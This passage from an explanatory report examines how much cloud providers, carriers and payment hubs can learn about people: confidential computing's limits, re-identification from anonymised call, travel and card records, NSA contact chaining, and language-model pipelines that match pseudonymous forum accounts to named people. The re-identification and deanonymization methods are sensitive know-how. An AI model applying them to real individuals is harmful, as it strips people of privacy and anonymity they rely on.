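| A technician acting alone | The hardware | Well against TEE.fail and DDRop, which also need control of the software |
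| The provider itself, by choice or under a government order | Both | Poorly, if it is willing to modify a server |

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a large provider is unlikely to attack its own servers, because being discovered would harm its reputation and future business far more than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial snooping, but much less so for a secret government order, which a provider may not be free to refuse and customers may never hear about.

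Attestation reports also don't reveal where a machine is. A company that claims to run its service at a reputable cloud provider could run it on a server in its own basement, where it can attach any hardware it likes to the memory. Rezabek and colleagues propose a second signed statement, from a security chip that the cloud provider vouches for, to show that the machine is in the provider's data centre. They built a working version on Google's cloud. It would protect people from the company whose service they use, but it requires more trust in the cloud provider, so it doesn't limit what the provider can see.

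After researchers showed that altered memory modules could make two addresses refer to the same location, AMD added a check at server startup, and the attestation report now shows whether that check was completed. Physical attacks may therefore become harder over time, even though they remain officially out of scope.

Confidential computing limits what a cloud provider can read. Without it, the provider can copy a machine's memory with a few commands and leave no trace the customer can find. When it is in use and up to date, the provider would have to run a complicated side-channel attack, exploit an unknown flaw or physically modify a server. This makes routine or large-scale reading much harder, but for a customer with a powerful adversary, it is not equivalent to keeping the data out of the cloud.

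### Private AI services

Several companies use protected hardware to run AI models on data that they say they can't read. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. It launched on servers with Apple's own chips, and the attacks on Intel and AMD chips don't directly apply to those.

Before sending a request, the phone obtains the public keys of several servers, with attestations of the software they run. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it, and it rejects any server whose software isn't listed in a public log, the same principle as Certificate Transparency. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a blind-signed credential proves that the user is entitled to the service without identifying them. Apple says that the servers delete each request after answering it and that its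 staff can't log in to look inside.

Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it, and has offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. This makes adding secret logging much riskier for Apple than it would be in an ordinary cloud service. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so users can't check a signature from an independent chip maker.

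Hornetz and colleagues list other examples. Meta uses protected hardware for AI features in WhatsApp. Google has used it for generative AI, and Anthropic has developed software for loading models securely into confidential machines. Microsoft's Azure rents out confidential machines with confidential GPUs. Hornetz and colleagues notified all five of these companies and OpenAI about TDXRay in November 2025. The researchers attacked only their own test program. How well each company's service would resist the attack depends on its hardware and on how it processes prompts.

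These arrangements are still exceptions. If an AI company runs an ordinary chatbot in a confidential machine rented from a cloud provider, the machine hides the prompt from the provider but not from the AI company. Hiding it from the AI company as well requires the user's device to check what the server's software does with the prompt, as an iPhone does with Private Cloud Compute.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

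Homomorphic encryption lets a provider compute on ciphertext without decrypting it, so the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. With the numbers from the blind-signature example, the shop encrypts 2 and 4 by raising each to the power of 3 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which gives 8 and 31. The provider multiplies 8 by 31 and gets 17 as the remainder. The shop decrypts 17 with its secret number 7 (17<sup>7</sup> mod 33) and gets 8, which is 2 × 4, although the provider never saw either number. This toy version isn't secure and can only multiply, but modern schemes can in principle carry out any computation. They are typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, and the encrypted data takes up far more space. If a language model ran 10,000 times slower, a one-second answer would take nearly three hours. Several companies are developing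 chips to speed up these computations. For now, the method is practical mainly for small tasks, such as Apple's caller lookup, in which an iPhone can check an unknown number against a company's database without revealing the number.

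## What metadata alone reveals about people and groups

Records of who dealt with whom, when and where are usually enough to single out a person, and they often reveal something private, such as an illness. Records covering many people also show who belongs to the same group and who connects its members. They are much less reliable as evidence of what anyone intends to do.

### How few facts single out one person

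Before sharing phone or payment records, companies usually remove the names and replace each phone or card number with a random code. But all of a person's records still appear under one code, so someone who knows a few of that person's movements can search for the code that matches. Unicity is the share of people in a dataset whom such a search would single out, given a certain number of known data points. A point might be one place at one time. To estimate unicity, researchers pick that number of points at random from one person's record, count how many records contain all of them, and repeat this for many people. A person is unique if only their own record matches.

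Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues introduced the term in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013). They had fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with each point made up of an antenna and an hour. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how two researchers found their own cards in a dataset of travel records, without names, from Myki, the public transport card used in Melbourne. They took the exact times of their journeys from their online accounts and searched the dataset for matching cards. One morning journey matched 48 cards for the first researcher and 59 for the second. Adding one evening journey left only one card for each, even though three of the four journeys were at busy commuting times. They confirmed the matches by checking when each card first appeared in the data.

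Unicity varies with how often a system records people. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that in phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people, and extra points raised the share only to about 80 percent. Phone users there made far fewer calls than Americans, so many left few records to match.

Enlarging a location dataset protects people from re-identification less than one might expect, even though it adds more people with similar habits. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22 percent or more, using areas of about one square kilometre and intervals of an hour. A United Nations centre for humanitarian data considers a risk of up to 5 percent acceptable.

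### Why 33 bits are enough

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of candidates. Since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to identify one of the world's eight billion people. A fact true of a fraction *f* of people provides log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) bits, so rare facts provide more information than common ones.

Knowing that a phone spends its nights in an area with 5,000 residents narrows its possible owners from eight billion people to 5,000, which provides 20.6 bits of information. If only one in 1,000 of those residents works in the area where the phone spends its days, that provides another 10 bits and leaves five people. A gym visit every Tuesday evening could provide the last 2.3 bits needed to identify the owner. The bits add up exactly only if the facts are independent. Where people live partly predicts which gym they use, so in practice the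 third fact provides a little less information.

Identifying one person among 1.5 million takes only 20.5 bits of information. Four points, each a place and time, provide that if each rules out all but about one person in 35. Being near a particular antenna at a particular hour normally rules out many more, so four points work well even when some of them are uninformative.

To put a name to a record that has been singled out, someone needs outside information about the same person. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists several cases in which this information was easy to find. Researchers used the film website IMDb to identify users in a Netflix dataset of film ratings, and photographs of celebrities getting into New York taxis made it possible to trace their journeys. Home and work addresses are often enough. According to an estimate cited in *Mobile Network Data for Public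 Health*, someone who had these addresses for a network's users could identify up to 35 percent of them from the two antennas each phone uses most.

A carrier seldom needs to re-identify its own subscribers, because it has their names on file. Unicity matters more for recipients of the carrier's "anonymous" data and for hubs that hold no names. A card network, for example, generally doesn't receive the cardholder's name, but it could find Alice's card if it learned where she had shopped on four occasions.

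### The dispute over card records

*Unique in the shopping mall* (De Montjoye et al., 2015) examined three months of card records from 1.1 million people. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90 percent of them. Knowing each purchase's approximate price made this easier.

In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a 2016 comment in *Science*, the anonymisation specialists Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer argued that the card study overestimated the risk. A person can be unique in a dataset without being identified, since the dataset may cover only some of a country's cardholders, and someone outside it may have made the same four purchases. In the comment's supplementary materials (2015), they dismissed unicity as "a neologism for the plain old uniqueness notion".

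Sánchez and his co-authors also argued that the card records had never been properly anonymised. Established methods make records less precise until each one is identical to several others, for example by replacing an exact shop and day with a district and a month. They applied such methods to an artificial dataset and reported that no record could be matched to one person with certainty and that the data remained useful for analysis.

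De Montjoye and his co-author Alex Pentland replied that the artificial dataset did not resemble modern ones, which contain a great many data points about each person, and that the critics' methods fail on such data. They concluded that removing identifying details should not be the basis for privacy policy.

The critics are right that 90 percent is not the share of people a stranger could name, but the reply is stronger on whether blurring the data can protect people in practice. Hiding someone who made four purchases among people with similar purchases is fairly easy, but hiding someone who made 400 requires blurring the data so much that it loses most of its value. Neither side disputes that people can be singled out in the hub's original records, which nobody has blurred.

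### Illness, religion and guns

The best-known test of what phone records reveal about private life is *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016). The Stanford researchers recruited 823 volunteers, who installed an app on their Android phones. The app collected the phone numbers and times of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts from the phones' logs, along with the length of each call. It also collected information from the volunteers' Facebook profiles, which the researchers could use to check some of their conclusions.

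The researchers first had to find out whose numbers the volunteers had called. *MetaPhone the Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (Mutchler, 2014) reports on an earlier stage of the project, in which 546 participants had been in contact with 33,688 different numbers. An automatic search of two public business directories, Yelp and Google Places, identified 18 percent of these. A more laborious combination of public records searches identified 91 of 100 numbers in an early test, according to The Verge Today's *Researchers show why the NSA's phone metadata is far from anonymous* (2013). Some of the 91 were probably businesses, which are easier to identify than private individuals because they advertise their numbers.

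Once a phone number is matched to a name, a single call can be revealing. The table shows the share of the 546 participants who had at least one call with each kind of organisation.

| Kind of organisation | Participants with at least one call |
|---|---|
| Any health service | 57% |
| Pharmacy | 30% |
| Legal services | 10% |
| Religious organisation | 8% |
| Mental health and family services | 8% |
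| Firearm sales and repair | 7% |
| Sexual and reproductive health | 6% |
| Cancer treatment | 1% |

A call to a pharmacy reveals almost nothing, but a call to a cancer clinic narrows the possibilities a good deal, though the patient may be a relative of the caller. To infer religion, the researchers assumed that each participant belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most. This matched the Facebook profile for 11 of the 15 participants who had both a stated religious status and a call to a religious organisation. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 92 percent.

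Patterns of calls reveal more than single calls. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists, spoke briefly with a medical laboratory, received calls from a pharmacy, and called the reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another made several calls to a shop specialising in AR semi-automatic rifles and spoke at length with the customer service line of a company that makes them. Public sources confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership.

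The researchers left other patterns unconfirmed because they considered them too sensitive to ask about. In three weeks, one participant contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics supplier, and a shop selling smoking accessories. The obvious inference is that this person was growing cannabis, although someone who had just moved house and grew tomatoes could have made most of the same calls.

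Mayer and Mutchler found earlier that automated analysis of calls and texts could detect private relationships, which show up in how often and when two people are in touch. Mayer and colleagues also estimated where people lived from the local businesses they called, so even records without cell locations give some indication of where a person lives.

In passages quoted by Boing Boing (2016), the researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" and their machine-learning techniques effective but rudimentary. They also wanted better information to check their inferences against, such as subscriber records and cell locations. A carrier has both, and it has years of call records, while the researchers had months. The study therefore gives a poor estimate of how many people have a secret in their phone records, but it probably understates what a carrier could infer about any one of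 them.

### Contact chaining

Contact chaining starts from one number, called the seed, and follows its calls outwards. Everyone in direct contact with the seed is one hop away, their contacts are two hops away, and so on. If each person has *d* contacts and nobody's contacts overlap, the *k*th hop reaches *d*<sup>*k*</sup> people.

| Hops from the seed | 75 contacts each | 100 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
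| 1 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 421,875 | 1,000,000 |

The 75-contact example comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency. The report examined a program under which the NSA collected the call records of most Americans and could trace contacts up to three hops from each seed number. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, and multiplying the third-hop figure by 300 gives more than 120 million numbers.

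The formula overestimates the reach because friends tend to have the same friends, so many of Alice's contacts' contacts are people she already knows. It also underestimates the reach because some numbers receive calls from millions of people. Mutchler (2013), in *MetaPhone*, reports that only one pair of the project's participants had ever called each other, yet more than 90 percent of participants belonged to a single connected network. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 percent of participants. Any two people who check their voicemail through that number are two hops apart, as are any two people who have answered the same telemarketer. An analyst can exclude such numbers, and court opinions suggest that NSA staff were allowed but not required to do so.

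The Stanford researchers estimated from their larger sample that two hops from one phone would reach roughly 25,000 people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The formula gives that result if each person has about 158 contacts. The government's own statistics suggest an even wider reach. In 2018, under a later and narrower program, the NSA collected records involving more than 19 million phone numbers. POGO, which campaigns against such programs, assumes 40 targets in *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*. This gives an average of 484,313 numbers per target, though POGO acknowledges that automated marketing calls probably inflate the average.

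At that scale, being two hops from a suspect means hardly anything. Chaining is useful when it shows how a suspect's contacts relate to one another. PCLOB gives the example of a suspect who often calls three numbers. If two of them also call each other, always around the time that one has spoken to the suspect, investigators would look at those two first. The third number, which has no other link to the suspect's circle, could belong to a dentist. An investigator with only the suspect's own records could not tell the three apart.

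### Finding the person in the middle

Centrality measures rank people by their position in a network. The simplest, degree, is the number of contacts a person has. Betweenness counts how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people. If several routes are equally short, each counts for a fraction.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl all call one another, and so do Eve, Finn and Gus. The only link between the two groups is Dana, who calls Carl and Eve. Dana has just two contacts, while Carl and Eve have three each, so a ranking by degree would place her below them. But all nine routes from someone in the first group to someone in the second pass through her. Carl and Eve each lie on eight routes between other people, so Dana has the highest betweenness in the network.

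Dana could be the organiser who keeps the two groups apart for security, a courier who knows nothing about the plan, or a babysitter who works for two families. The method identifies who connects people but not why, and it works badly if some calls are missing. If Ann and Finn also talk through an app that the carrier can't identify, Dana is less important than she seems. A careful organiser may call nobody and so not appear in the network.

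Group structure can be sensitive even when nobody is a suspect. A list of the people who regularly call a campaign group's office is a fair approximation of its staff and most active supporters. PCLOB warned that collecting everyone's call records would discourage people from contacting advocacy groups and journalists.

The pattern of contacts can also identify a person. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022), Ana-Maria Creţu, de Montjoye and colleagues used phone records from more than 40,000 people. They trained a neural network to turn each person's calls and texts, along with those of their contacts, into a profile, then looked for the same people in later records without using names or numbers. The best match was the right person 52 percent of the time, and 24 percent of the time after 20 weeks, compared with about once in 40,000 attempts for a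 random guess. Alice could therefore change her phone and number and still be recognisable from how she and her friends keep in touch.

App use is a similarly persistent habit. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* tracked the apps used by 3.5 million people in 33 countries over twelve months. People kept trying new apps and dropping others, but their selection changed slowly from month to month. An old record can therefore still help find someone in a new dataset, although it becomes less reliable with time.

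### What intelligence agencies gained from call records

Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, said in 2013 that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, agreed in a public debate in 2014 and added, "We kill people based on metadata." He then said that the government did not use Americans' phone records in that way.

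PCLOB had reached a very different conclusion about those records a few months earlier. Its members saw classified files and questioned the agencies about twelve cases that the government had presented as successes. They sorted the cases by seven kinds of benefit, and some cases fell under more than one.

| Kind of benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
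| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Providing leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

PCLOB found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The agencies chose the twelve cases it reviewed, so a random selection would probably not have shown more benefit.

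The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin in San Diego. In 2007, the NSA found an indirect connection between his phone and a number in Somalia that it was tracking for links to Al Shabaab, a militant group. Moalin and three others were convicted in 2013 of sending the group money, but not of planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations, so PCLOB thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

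Officials more often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had been monitoring the email of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted messages from someone in the United States asking for the right mixture of ingredients for an explosive. The FBI traced the messages to Najibullah Zazi in Colorado. Call records later provided one previously unknown phone number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

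Congress ended the bulk program in 2015. Under its replacement, the phone companies kept the records and provided those within two hops of an approved target. A second PCLOB report, in 2020, found that this version had cost more than $100 million over three years and produced only 15 intelligence reports. The FBI learned something it didn't already have in only two instances. The NSA also had repeated problems with inaccurate data, and it had stopped using the program by the time of the report.

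PCLOB attributed part of the low yield to changes in technology since the first program. People had presumably moved many conversations to apps, which leave no call record at the carrier. If so, the agencies might have learned more from a messaging service's records than from a phone company's.

PCLOB accepted that intelligence tools can be valuable without ever providing the decisive clue, but it wanted stronger evidence of success from a program that covered nearly everyone. Defenders of such programs can point out that attacks are rare and that a tool may prove useful only once in twenty years. Even so, PCLOB's demand was reasonable after seven years and twelve hand-picked cases.

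### Known targets and unknown ones

Hayden and Baker's claims about metadata can be true even though PCLOB was right about the program. In most of the successful uses in the twelve cases, investigators started with a known suspect and could then establish whom he called, how often, and whether he had contacts in the United States. This information was useful, but the FBI had usually already obtained it with a subpoena or a similar demand for one person's records. PCLOB's main objection was that collecting everyone else's records added almost nothing.

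Hayden's remark about killing also concerns people an agency has already chosen as targets. Metadata can show where a target's phone is, and perhaps whether its pattern of calls still looks like the target's. The danger is that someone else may be carrying the phone, and its records can't rule that out.

Finding an unknown terrorist is much harder. Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, as with rare topics in traffic analysis. Analysts also have very few known cases to show them what a plot looks like in call records, and no reason to expect the next plot to look the same. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that these detection methods have inherent limits when agencies apply them to mass surveillance data.

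PCLOB's findings are only indirect evidence on whether an agency could find plotters by their calling habits alone. The NSA said it didn't search the bulk records for suspicious patterns, and every search had to start from a specific number or other identifier. The program did test whether tracing contacts outwards from known suspects would turn up unknown ones, and that happened at most once in seven years.

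How hard it is to identify people from metadata depends on what someone is looking for. Terrorist plots are extremely rare and have no typical calling pattern. Pregnancy, debt and divorce are common, and each tends to involve calls or payments to recognisable organisations. A carrier or card network sorting its customers by such traits would face far fewer false alarms than an agency looking for terrorists, and it would lose little if some of its guesses were wrong.

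### What the records leave out

Metadata rarely reveals intent. Suppose the heads of two rival companies have six long calls in a week, and each calls a law firm after the last one. A carrier could reasonably guess that the companies are discussing a merger, but the calls would also fit a lawsuit, a joint complaint to a regulator, or an illegal agreement on prices. If the calls then stop, the two sides may have reached a deal or given up.

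The terms of an agreement are even harder to recover. Call records might show that a landlord and tenant spoke before the rent was due, but not whether the landlord agreed to wait. Payment records contain more, because the amount is one of the terms. A monthly transfer that drops from $1,400 to $1,250 suggests someone negotiated a reduction. The records still wouldn't show what the tenant promised in return, such as repainting the kitchen or staying another year.

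Metadata reveals plans mainly when they require recorded preparation. A payment to an airline or a call to a removal company suggests that someone plans to travel or move, but a decision that someone has only discussed or thought about leaves no such trace. An observer can also use a person's regular routine to predict where their phone will be next Tuesday.

The subway case shows the difference between metadata and content. Since the NSA was already watching the courier, a bare record of the emails would have shown that someone in the United States was in contact with Al Qaeda, which alone would have justified an investigation. But the text of the emails revealed that he was trying to make explosives, and their urgent tone suggested that an attack was close.

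## What an AI can extract from records a hub already reads

An AI can find patterns in a hub's existing records that earlier software missed, and it can read millions of files that no team of analysts would have time for. It can't discover facts that left no trace in the records. How much a hub would gain from better analysis therefore depends on whether it lacks the analysts or the data to answer a given question.

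### How a transaction model works

Visa and the banking app Revolut have already trained large models on payment records. These models use the transformer, the design behind most language models, but process payments instead of words.

A card network logs payments as they arrive, so payments from millions of cards are mixed together. The software groups the payments by card and sorts each group by time. Alice's history might begin with $4 at a café on Monday, $12 at a railway station on Tuesday and $80 at a shoe shop on Friday. The model converts the fields of each payment, such as the merchant, the amount and the time since the last payment, into a list of numbers. Its transformer then combines each payment's list with those of the payments before it.

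During training, the model predicts the next payment in a history. The software compares the prediction with what the cardholder did and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the right answer more likely. Another method hides some of the fields and has the model fill them in. In both cases the records supply the answers, so a company can train on billions of payments without anyone labeling them by hand.

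A trained model can also turn a card's whole history into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Cards used in similar ways get similar embeddings. To predict defaults, a bank can train a small extra model on the embeddings of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. It can reuse the same embeddings to detect fraud or choose advertisements.

### What Visa's models gained

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Visa trained on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model was 111 percent better than Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal payments, according to an internal measure that Visa doesn't disclose. A version trained only for that task was 96 percent better, so learning to predict everything else contributed only a small part of the gain. The model's embeddings also improved a merchant recommendation system by an average of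 104 percent (the paper's introduction says 90 percent).

TREASURE correctly predicted the exact merchant of a cardholder's next payment 14 percent of the time and the category 43 percent of the time. More training data kept improving the model, while the gains from making it larger levelled off. When the paper appeared, Visa was still working towards full deployment.

*TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, reports a smaller improvement of about 22 percent over a production model for detecting anomalies. That model had access to some 400 additional features for each payment, which specialists had designed for the task. Simpler versions of TransactionGPT, which had only the basic payment fields, did about 90 percent worse than the production model, so the transformer evidently could not make up for the missing features.

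### Where a larger model helped Revolut

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of records, with 24 billion events from 26 million Revolut users. The events include payments, trades, messages from Revolut and taps in the app. Revolut calls the data fully anonymised, but the average user's history has more than 900 events, and in the card study described earlier, four purchases were enough to single out most people.

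The researchers trained PRAGMA in three sizes by hiding parts of the records. They compared each size with Revolut's own model for each task and published only relative changes.

| Task | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan defaults | +70% | +98% | +130% |
| Finding fraud (recall) | +33% | +66% | +65% |
| Predicting which products a customer will take up | +11% | +32% | +41% |
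| Recognising recurring payments | +5.2% | +5.8% | +5.6% |
| Predicting whether a customer will be profitable | −1.2% | +0.3% | +1.8% |

The 130 percent gain is in the area under the precision–recall curve, which is low to begin with when defaults are rare, so the absolute improvement may be small, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.23. The gain was 12 percent on another common measure, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid.

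A model a hundred times larger was hardly any better at recognising recurring payments. PRAGMA also did 47 percent worse than Revolut's existing model at detecting money laundering. Launderers move money between accounts, and PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately, whereas the existing model uses links between customers. Part of the gap may also come from the simpler method used to adapt PRAGMA for this test.

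### Carriers' models

Published work on carriers' records is less advanced. *MobiGPT* (2025) presents a model that forecasts several kinds of mobile network data, and calls it the first of its kind. *GTS-LUM* (2025) applies language models to the behaviour of telecom customers.

Much of the other work predicts which customers will leave. According to *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), most recent studies of this kind test their models on small, static public datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) compared newer, pre-trained models with an older method based on decision trees. It found no reliable difference between any of the models on the two most used datasets. The newer models had a significant advantage only on data from two operators.

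*An Efficient Machine Learning-based Framework for Detection and Prevention of Frauds* (Hegde and Shah, 2026) reports 99.9 percent accuracy at finding fraud among 101,174 customers. Only 8,830 were fraudulent, so a program that called everyone honest would have been 91 percent accurate. The result comes from a single dataset, and fraud at another carrier may look different. Carriers may have better models they don't publish, but the public evidence doesn't show gains like Visa's or Revolut's.

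### Recognising people from what they write

Hubs also hold readable text, including ordinary email, SMS messages, notes on bank transfers and chatbot conversations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out who wrote such text.

In the first experiment, researchers gave an AI agent with web search summaries of what 338 people had written on Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers after removing names and links from the material it saw. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 percent at 90 percent precision. It identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had posted about their careers, probably because their comments were less distinctive.

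The agent also tried to identify scientists from interviews they had given to an AI interviewer about their research. Anthropic, which published the interviews, had removed some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who discussed past work, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. The interviews probably resemble the data on an AI company's servers more than forum posts do.

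The second experiment started with 987 known people and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A hub that knows its customers' names could do the same. The system worked in four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each person and each account revealed.
2. A program converted the summaries into embeddings and found the 100 accounts most similar to each person.
3. A language model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice.
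4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, so the researchers could discard doubtful matches.

The researchers repeated the test with smaller pools of accounts and extended the trend to larger ones. The table gives recall at 90 percent precision.

| Accounts to choose from | All four steps | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
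| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% | 0% |

With all four steps, recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. At 99 percent precision and 89,000 accounts, the paper reports 45 percent recall in its main results and 33 percent in its test of pool sizes.

These figures probably overestimate the risk to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn have little reason to hide, and their posts may reveal more about them even after a program has deleted their names. Everyone in this test also had a matching account, which a real searcher couldn't assume.

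Lermen and colleagues addressed the last problem in a separate test on Reddit users. They conclude that their method would still find at least 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. That conclusion goes beyond the data because it requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and as in the Whisper Leak test, the sample is too small to confirm such a low rate. It included only 5,000 searches without a match, which is far too few.

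Language models can also infer personal traits without identifying anyone. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents whose developers reported 85 to 92 percent accuracy at extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts. An advertiser or lender may want only an attribute such as occupation or income.

### What it costs to read a million files

Suppose a hub gives a language model 2,000 tokens of records about each of a million people. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, processing those two billion tokens would cost $4,000. A 200-token report on each person would add $2,000 if output costs $10 per million tokens. The total would be $6,000, or $60,000 at ten times these prices.

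Two thousand tokens are about 1,500 words, which a human analyst would read in about six minutes. A million files would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. At $40 an hour, the reading would cost $4 million, a thousand times as much as the model's input.

At the same price, an operator could afford to read the records of a whole network. If a payment takes 20 tokens, 100 payments take 2,000. Visa's network has more than four billion cards and other payment credentials, and reading 100 payments for each would cost about $16 million. A specialised model can process payment records with less computing time than a general language model. TransactionGPT took 0.27 milliseconds on one graphics processor to predict the category of a card's next purchase, or under five minutes for a million predictions. A general language model adapted to the task took 84.9 milliseconds per prediction,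 or about a day for a million, and was less accurate.

Investigating people costs far more than reading about them. The web-searching agent cost $1 to $4 per person, so investigating a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same search could take a human investigator hours. At two hours per search and $40 an hour, a million searches by human investigators would cost $80 million.

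They argue that the effort this required used to protect most pseudonymous users, because investigators reserved it for important targets. Something similar applies to a hub's records. A company that could once examine only a few hundred customers closely can now have software examine all of them. It would still face the false alarms that come with any search for something rare. A second reading of every flagged file would correct some of the first reader's mistakes, but no number of readings can separate two people whose records look the same.

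### The limit on any analysis

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let *X* be a fact, *Y* a record, and *Z* anything that someone computes from *Y* without other information about *X*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. No calculation on *Y* can increase it.

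Suppose half of the customers who pay $12 at a pharmacy buy a pregnancy test and the other half buy cough syrup. The card network receives the record "pharmacy, $12" in both cases. Identifying the product takes one bit of information, and the record contains none of it, so even the best possible analyst would be right only half the time.

Now suppose the two products usually have different prices, so that the price indicates the right one 90 percent of the time. The record then contains 0.53 bits of information about the purchase. A poor analyst might ignore the price and extract none of this information, but even a perfect analyst would identify the right product only 90 percent of the time.

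The theorem also applies to each step of a longer analysis. In the Reddit test, the search step passed on 15 of 10,000 accounts, and the right one was among them about 80 percent of the time. The language model that chose from the 15 therefore could not find more than about 80 percent of the matches, however well it reasoned.

The theorem does not account for how much work a calculation takes. A recorded TLS handshake contains enough information to determine the key, and only the difficulty of calculating it protects the session.

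### Ways round the limit without decryption

The inequality holds for a fixed record, and a hub can add to what it knows. If *W* is some further source of information, then

*I*(*X*; *Y*, *W*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *W* | *Y*),

where the last term is what *W* reveals to someone who already has *Y*. If the pharmacy customer pays at a maternity shop six months later, the network can go back to the $12 payment and make a much better guess about it.

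More records about a person can make it much easier to match their profiles, and a hub accumulates such records for as long as it operates. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised forums, and had an AI system match the profiles by the films discussed in them. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3 percent of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48 percent of those whose profiles had ten or more.

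An AI can also learn about a customer from other people's records. In one test, TransactionGPT predicted where a cardholder would eat next from earlier restaurant payments, with no information about location. People tend to eat at places near each other, so the model could learn from everyone's payments which restaurants are close together. Its first guess was in the right city 42 percent of the time and in the right US state 84 percent of the time. Its embeddings of restaurants at the Dallas/Fort Worth and Charlotte airports overlapped, possibly because both airports are American Airlines hubs and serve many of the same travellers. A customer who withholds a fact from a hub may therefore still reveal it by sharing habits with people who disclosed it.

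Outside data can connect a record to a name, as web search did for the scientists.

Prior knowledge can make up for a short payment history. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a model that predicts when a small business will next receive or make a particular payment. A language model first labels each payment, using background knowledge such as the fact that Gusto and ADP are payroll companies. A new series of payments to one of them is therefore probably wages, which will continue. For series with only three to five payments, the prediction model correctly predicted over six times as many of the next payments as the lender's previous method, which used only timing. It has 2.7 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in PRAGMA's largest version.

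Such knowledge doesn't help with every task. When Revolut added a pre-trained language model to PRAGMA to interpret text, default prediction improved by 16 percent, performance on recurring payments barely changed, and product recommendations became 6 percent worse.

### How much a far more capable system would gain

Experiments that improve the analysis while keeping the records roughly the same give some indication of what an AI can extract from records a hub already reads. The figures for matching are recall, and those for restaurants show how often the first guess was correct.

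| Task | Weaker analysis | Stronger analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people to forum accounts, 90% precision | 0.1% (comparison of listed attributes) | 54% (language models) |
| The same, 99% precision | 36% (model reasons briefly) | 45% (model reasons at length) |
| Matching film fans' profiles, 90% precision | 5.2% (model reasons briefly) | 8.5% (model reasons at length) |
| Predicting the next restaurant | 11.9% (older recommendation model) | 14.2% (TransactionGPT) |

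The forum comments in the first task contained plenty of identifying details, but before language models, only a person could have put them together, and there were too few analysts to do it. Part of the improvement also comes from using more of the text, since the older method compared only 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

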